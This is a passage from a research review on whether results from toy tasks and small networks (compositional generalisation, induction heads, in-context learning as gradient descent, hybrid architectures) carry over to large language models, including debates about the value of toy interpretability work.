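Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary networks learn to combine parts as data and model size grow, as long as training covers enough of the space of tasks. *COGITAO* (2025) tested the idea on visual puzzles and found no significant gain when networks grew from 1 million to 25 million weights. The test was narrow because the training set stayed at 100,000 examples and even the largest network was small.

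Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and the variety of data separately in vision models. More examples of the same combinations were not enough, and accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations. More combinations helped, even when the amount of data stayed the same.

In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the scale of the random starting weights and the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. They kept the network's size and the data fixed. The network received a number and two operations, each either adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 or subtracting 8. For example, 23 followed by "add 5, add 1" gives 29. They trained the network on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of operations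 and withheld the two that combine subtracting 2 with subtracting 8.

Networks with large starting weights failed even on familiar pairs of operations when the numbers were new. Those with medium weights handled familiar pairs but not the withheld ones, and those with small weights handled both. Strong weight decay also helped. When the researchers hid the second operation from the successful networks, inputs with the same intermediate number, such as 20 + 5 and 24 + 1, produced similar activity. These networks had apparently learned the operations separately rather than learning each pair as a unit.

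They answered directly, and no training pair subtracts 10 in total, so this combination also amounts to a new function. But it is an easy one because a network can add the two offsets in either order, as *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) points out for a later version of the task. The experiment does not show that small starting weights would let a network chain random tables.

The same settings also improved accuracy on SCAN's "turn left" test and on COGS. GPT-2 models trained on natural text and code predicted text better when their starting weights were small. But in another group's experiments, two-layer transformers scored zero on SCAN's "jump" test under every training schedule.

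### Which choices change the verdict

| Design choice | What it changed | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out steps | Withheld chains of random tables went from 0% to nearly 100% (Pruthi and colleagues) | Functions in unfamiliar places; variables with two paths to the output |
| Coverage | Problems with enough shared contexts became solvable, while others stayed at chance (Chang and colleagues) | Variables with two paths to the output |
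| Depth | Reusing weights across layers improved direct answers about facts that had appeared only singly (Wang and colleagues) | Larger networks without reuse still scored zero |
| Diversity | With written steps, 100 varied combinations gave 100%, against 14% for single functions (Ramesh and colleagues) | Direct answers, even after 2,000 combinations |
| Small starting weights and strong weight decay | Withheld pairs of additions and subtractions became solvable without steps (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) | SCAN's "jump" |

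## Which toy findings hold in large models, and how over-generalising happens

The GPT-2 result of Zhang, Lin and colleagues is a transfer check, but a limited one, because small starting weights may have improved the language models for reasons that have nothing to do with combining operations. From weakest to strongest, a transfer check can establish that:

1. a large model behaves like the toy network;
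2. the large model contains the same internal structure and uses it;
3. a prediction about large models, based on the toy result and written down beforehand, comes true;
4. a change to a large model's data or architecture, suggested by the toy result, has the expected effect.

### Similar behaviour

Similar behaviour can have different causes, as de la Fuente and Conmy's *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) illustrates. Earlier work on Claude had suggested that a behaviour generalises better if the training data includes the reason for it as well as examples. To look for the same effect in a very simple setting, de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on maths answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer began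 with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

So far the small experiment matches the large one. But when the opening sentence was irrelevant ("This is one question from a larger set of problems"), the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. The paper offers no explanation for this. Much of the effect evidently came from something other than the reason, and without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the match with Claude would have looked much closer than it was.

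### Induction heads

The best-known structure that researchers found first in small networks and then in large ones is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after taking apart transformers with two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" later comes up again:

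1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Potter", it records that the previous token was "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", a head in the second layer searches for a position whose previous token was "Harry", and finds "Potter".
3. The second head copies "Potter" into the prediction.

A one-layer network cannot do this, because its attention can match "Potter" only by the word itself, not by what came before it. The method works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens, so researchers can find these heads by giving a model the same random tokens twice.

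Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in the same period the models suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each position could also match on the token before it. This allowed even one-layer models to form induction heads, and these models showed the same sudden improvement, as expected if induction heads cause it.

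In the small attention-only models, removing the heads also removed most of the models' ability to use earlier text. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had only correlational evidence for the large models.

Later work on models of intermediate size includes interventions. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models a puzzle with invented word endings. A prompt might establish that "-il" means small, "-or" big, "-um" one and "-nak" many, then show three of the four combinations, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and ask for "big many wug". The answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example writes "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and Qwen3-1.7B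 did not.

They then took the 16 strongest induction heads in two Pythia models and replaced their output with output from other prompts. Accuracy on combinations that the prompt had already shown fell from 66% to 26% in an early version of the 1.4-billion-weight model, and from 81% to 56% in the finished 2.8-billion-weight model. So the heads contribute to copying in models trained on natural text. But accuracy on the missing combination rose only from 3% to 7% in the smaller model and from 5% to 11% in the larger one, so reducing the copying did little to make the models combine the endings.

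Induction heads are a success for toy models more than for toy tasks, because the two-layer networks were trained on natural text, as large models are, and only their size was artificial. A toy control task also changes the data, so a network trained on one can differ from a large model in one more way. For example, the calendar circles in Llama had the shape that modular addition had led researchers to expect, but the model did not use them to add.

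### Predictions made in advance

De la Fuente and Conmy also report a successful prediction. Fine-tuning a model on text that another model wrote can damage its other abilities. To isolate the cause, they had either GPT-4.1 or the student model itself, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same answers. Students trained on their own rewrites kept more accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Rewrites by a stronger model, Sonnet 5, also did damage, while those by a larger Qwen model did not. The damage apparently depended on how close the text was to the student's own, not on how capable its writer was.

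They applied this to Qwen3-32B, which had lost accuracy on GPQA after fine-tuning on answers written by Claude. When they mixed in ordinary questions that Qwen3-32B had answered itself, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. As they predicted, Sonnet's answers to the same questions did not help. When the model trained on its own answers only after the fine-tuning, its accuracy recovered but the taught behaviour faded.

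This meets the requirements for both a prediction and a change that works at scale, with two reservations. First, the small experiments used ready-made language models, so nobody knew all the rules behind their data, which makes the experiments closer to model organisms than to toy control tasks in this respect. Second, the idea of mixing in a model's own answers came from earlier work, and the small experiments helped to isolate why it should work.

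Yang, Guo and colleagues found that, somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens into OLMo-2-7B's training, the question began to influence the model's answers to the endings puzzle more than the closest example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.8 trillion tokens. They predicted the same order when they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the puzzle, with at least 250 updates between the two events. Instead, both happened within about 20 updates, and accuracy sometimes rose first.

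A network trained directly on a task can therefore learn the parts of the task in a different order from one that learns it gradually from natural text. This is a problem for toy experiments on emergence, which nearly always train directly on the task.

### Toy tasks that help to choose architectures

Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Gated convolutions need less computation and use learned filters to mix information from nearby and distant tokens. In a standard toy test of recall, the network reads a list of pairs, such as "A 4, B 3, C 6", and then has to give the number paired with one of the letters. Gated convolutions could solve this test perfectly, which suggested that nothing important was lost by using them instead of attention.

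In *Zoology*, however, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 attention and gated-convolution language models and found that the gated convolutions did worse on natural text, by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Words that depended on recalling something mentioned earlier in the text accounted for 82% of the gap. An attention model with 70 million weights predicted these words better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

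The old toy task did not reveal the weakness because each sequence contained only one question, at the end. Natural text requires recall many times, at unpredictable places. Arora and colleagues therefore built a version with several questions per sequence. On their version, gated convolutions had to grow wider as sequences got longer, but attention did not. Arora and colleagues used this result to design hybrids that apply attention only where the input requires it. The hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap on natural text.

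Poli and colleagues extended the approach in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), known as MAD. They scored designs on small tasks, such as recalling and compressing token sequences, and trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Designs that scored higher on the small tasks tended to predict natural text better for the same amount of training computation. Some of the resulting hybrids outperformed the leading transformer, convolutional and recurrent designs of the time.

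These are the clearest cases of toy tasks that led to improvements in language models. Scores on the tasks predict only how designs rank, and a high score on recall does not explain how a model reasons. Researchers can keep checking the predicted rankings against loss on real text.

### Toy tasks as training data

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to teach SmolLM2-1.7B a skill that language models lack by training it on a toy task. They continued its training for a billion tokens, replacing 3% of the text with synthetic documents that contained definitions of word endings followed by questions about them. The model then wrote the exact missing form 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary text. Its performance on ordinary text did not measurably worsen. But its scores on five other tasks, including SCAN commands with examples in the prompt, each changed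 by no more than three percentage points.

The last result is less conclusive than it sounds, because none of the five tasks met the standard the researchers had set in advance for a fair test at this size. Better evidence comes from five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. After a lighter form of fine-tuning on the same documents, they wrote the missing form correctly in 91 to 100% of cases, but none passed the joint test for transfer to other tasks. Llama-3.1 gained 12 points on one task and lost 7 on SCAN, and OLMo-2 lost 17 to 22 points on SCAN.

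In a smaller model with 360 million weights, the skill carried over to versions of the puzzle with code words and with noun endings from Southern Quechua, so it was not tied to particular endings. But it carried over only to puzzles of the same general form.

Training on another kind of data did transfer. The researchers had a language model turn passages from real documents into exercises that define a label or rule and then ask a question that depends on it. Compared with fine-tuning on the original documents, fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises raised its accuracy at sorting texts into categories with made-up names by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three unfamiliar collections. The exercises had no effect on the endings puzzle. The models improved at the particular use of the prompt they had practised, and neither kind of training seems to have improved a general skill of following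 definitions.

*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) separates three properties of training tasks and data that are easy to confuse. A task is diagnostic if a model's loss on it follows the general progress of training, and teachable if more examples of the task lower that loss. A source of data transfers if giving it a larger share of the training mixture improves performance on something else.

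Rubin trained small code models on a mixture of 70% ordinary Python and 30% data from up to three other sources: coding instructions with answers, 12 new synthetic tasks related to programming, and 15 standard toy tasks, including parity, brackets and SCAN. More examples detectably lowered the loss on ten of the new tasks but only four of the standard ones. After correction for the number of tests, the improvement was still detectable on six of the new tasks and two of the standard ones.

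All the models then had the same fine-tuning on coding instructions and wrote 20 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. These are the shares of problems that they solved at least once, for mixtures without the standard toy tasks:

| Share of the 30% from new synthetic tasks | Share from coding instructions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 75% | 25% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
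| 25% | 75% | 22.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 19.5% |

A model trained on Python alone solved 16.5% of the problems. A small share of synthetic tasks therefore seemed to help, but synthetic tasks alone did not, even though they were the most teachable source. The differences are small (the best mixture solved 37 problems and coding instructions alone solved 32), so the exact optimum is uncertain. The coding instructions also had an advantage because the fine-tuning reused the same collection.

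Rubin also let a program adjust the mixture during training to favour whatever data it expected to reduce loss fastest. Within 5,000 updates, the program had cut the coding instructions to less than 5% of the adjustable part of the mixture, and the resulting models solved 2.4 to 11 percentage points fewer problems than those trained on fixed mixtures. How quickly a model learned a toy task was a poor guide to how much the task helped with real code. The tasks in *Zoology* and MAD can therefore be good for comparing designs even if they would make poor training data.

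### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the model performs gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, in its activations as it reads the examples.

In the toy version, a network reads pairs of numbers x and y that follow a hidden linear rule, and has to predict y for a new x. Suppose a learner starts with a weight w of zero and makes one gradient update on N examples, with learning rate η. It gets

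w = (η/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ

and its prediction for a new x is therefore

wx = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head can calculate the second formula directly. It multiplies the new x by each xᵢ, uses the product to weight yᵢ, and adds up the weighted values. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.4, this gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". The calculation requires linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes attention weights add up to one in ordinary transformers.

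Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a transformer do this, and Akyürek and colleagues gave a more complicated construction. Neither construction settled whether training would find such weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) addresses that question. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the best possible network of this simple kind performs one gradient step with the directions rescaled, and each layer of a deeper network can perform another step.

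Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that two claims have become confused. The first, which the toy results support, is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that this equivalence holds for any model trained on ordinary text and for any well-defined task. The toy networks are poor evidence for the second claim because they were trained only on sequences of examples from the same family of problems as the test. A language model never gets such training, and its ability to learn from examples is a by-product of training on text.

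Their other arguments vary in strength. One is that more than 99.99% of the entries in some of von Oswald's matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA, whereas the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. Rotating the activation space and adjusting the weights to match removes nearly all the zeros without changing what the network computes. A more serious objection is that the constructed weights contain the factor η/N, so they would have to change with the number of examples in the prompt.

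Shen and colleagues also note that ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples and so ignores their order, while language models are sensitive to it. They confirmed this sensitivity on LLaMA-7B with eight news examples in ten orders. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole batch, but not with a procedure that updates after each example, which would also depend on order. They also fine-tuned language models on the examples and found that this changed the models' outputs in different ways than prompting did. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

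More recent work does apply to large models, but proves something different. *Learning without training* (2025) starts from the fact that the context changes what attention passes to the feed-forward network. Let a be attention's output for the question alone, d the change due to the context, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Then

W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ/‖a‖²) a

since aᵀa = ‖a‖². Adding the context therefore has the same effect as leaving it out and changing the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends this to the designs of Llama and Gemma.

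The identity is exact, but it holds for any context, including gibberish, and for a network with random weights, so it cannot by itself explain why a trained model learns anything useful from examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and points out that the updates can also be written as gradient steps on a special objective. However, it acknowledges that the updates differ for every token and must be recalculated each time, so they do not add up to one updated model that could answer further questions. The paper leaves analysing these updates in models trained on language to future work.

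### How over-generalising happens

The dispute over gradient descent shows several ways a correct toy result can turn into a doubtful claim about large models. One is using a single term for different phenomena. Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. In the regression experiments it means fitting a line to labelled examples, and chatbot users usually mean following a pattern after a few demonstrations. Evidence that induction heads or gradient steps explain one of these need not apply to the others. The terms "emergence" and "composition" also cover different phenomena.

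A small network's design may also allow few solutions. The output of a single linear attention head is always a sum of values, each weighted by a product of two vectors, which is already nearly the form of a gradient step. Finding a gradient step in such a network therefore reflects its design more than what transformers tend to learn. Similarly, two attention layers without feed-forward networks can do little with earlier text except move and copy it. Copying unsurprisingly explains most of their behaviour, but it is only one of many methods in a model with dozens of layers.

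Toy data also usually leaves out whatever would favour another solution. Llama, for example, could use ordinary addition for months, an option that the small clock networks lacked. The old recall test always put its single question in the same place, so a network that could not recall things flexibly still passed. The endings puzzle is better designed because copying and combining give different answers, so the experimenter can tell which method a model uses.

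Researchers also tend to keep the tasks that show an effect clearly, as Prystawski and colleagues did with their Bayes nets, so a success does not show how common the effect is. Neel Nanda, commenting later on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, says he had, half by accident, picked a problem that was unusually easy to interpret, with a small model and a clean algorithmic task.

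Experimenters can detect most of these errors in advance by adding a rival solution to the data, repeating the experiment with a larger network, drawing tasks at random from a family, or writing down which meaning of a term the result concerns. They still need to check afterwards whether the finding transfers to a large model, since nobody can list every solution available to one.

### How possibly and how actually

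Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how a phenomenon could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that produces it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) uses this distinction to ask what linguists can learn about people from language models, and the distinction applies equally well to toy tasks.

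Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters stand on a grid, and a counter moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The counters soon sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods. This result undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, although Schelling did not try to make the grid resemble a real city and the model does not explain why any particular city is segregated. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that we learn from models like this by changing our confidence in claims of the form "Y is impossible without X".

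The Bayes nets are a how-possibly explanation of the reasoning gap, because they show that local training data can produce one. The deep linear network is a how-possibly explanation of sudden learning. Neither experiment had to resemble a chatbot to show what is possible. But one phenomenon can have many how-possibly explanations. Gradient steps, copying by induction heads, and guessing which familiar task the examples belong to could each produce some in-context learning, and the existence of one is no evidence against the others.

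Suzuki and Sugawara think a language model is a how-actually explanation of human language only if it takes the same kind of input as people, broadly predicts their behaviour, and has internal workings that correspond to the brain's at a suitable level of abstraction. The first two kinds of transfer check apply much the same criteria to a toy network and a large model. Suzuki and Sugawara see a continuum between possible and actual explanations. They think people on both sides of the linguistic debate wrongly treat the distinction as all or nothing, either dismissing a model because it is not an actual explanation or mistaking a possible explanation for an actual one. Generalising from DataAlchemy to all chain-of-thought reasoning is an example of the second mistake.

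### Are toy problems worth the effort?

In late 2022, Nanda recommended studying toy language models, which train on real text like large ones but have only one to four layers. He argued that researchers may find mechanisms in them that recur in large models, with induction heads as the main example, and can learn which methods of analysis work. He was less sure of the second benefit, because some methods that work well on toy models generalise poorly. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify the effort, provided that researchers carefully tested how much did.

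The following year, Stephen Casper, a critic of much of this research, replied in effect that the field relied too much on toy tasks. People use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve by writing a program. If a task is so simple that a researcher can guess the algorithm beforehand, finding that algorithm in the network is little evidence of success in harder cases. Casper also complained that researchers rarely explained why they had chosen their tasks, which makes it possible to pick only the ones that work. He accepted exploratory work on toy tasks but did not want it to take up most of the field's effort. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly calls for studying problems that matter, though it also defends the search for deep causal theories.

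Casper's criticism is strongest against work meant to build tools for inspecting dangerous systems. It has less force when researchers are testing whether a suspected cause can produce an effect, because a known answer helps there. Toy tasks also need few resources, and they let researchers tackle one difficulty at a time and drop the ideas that fail on larger models. *Zoology* is a good example, because the researchers noticed that the toy task did not match real text and fixed it.

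Nanda has moved towards Casper's position. By September 2025 he no longer recommended work on networks trained on algorithmic tasks, including work like his own on grokking. He thought this work had shown that such networks are sometimes interpretable, but he doubted that more specific findings would generalise. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of measurable tasks on current ones.

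Arguing from theory, Simon and colleagues call the failure of general laws in small, handcrafted cases "the price we will pay" for a simple account of the networks that people actually use. They also observe that common regularities have become more visible as networks have grown and designs have converged. If so, a small network may be harder to describe by a general law than a large one, just as a few gas molecules have no well-defined temperature.

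This counts against small networks more than against simple tasks. Many of the theories that Simon and colleagues favour concern very simple data but assume networks of unlimited width. An experimenter can do something similar by keeping the task small and enlarging the network, as Chang and colleagues did with their random lookup tables.
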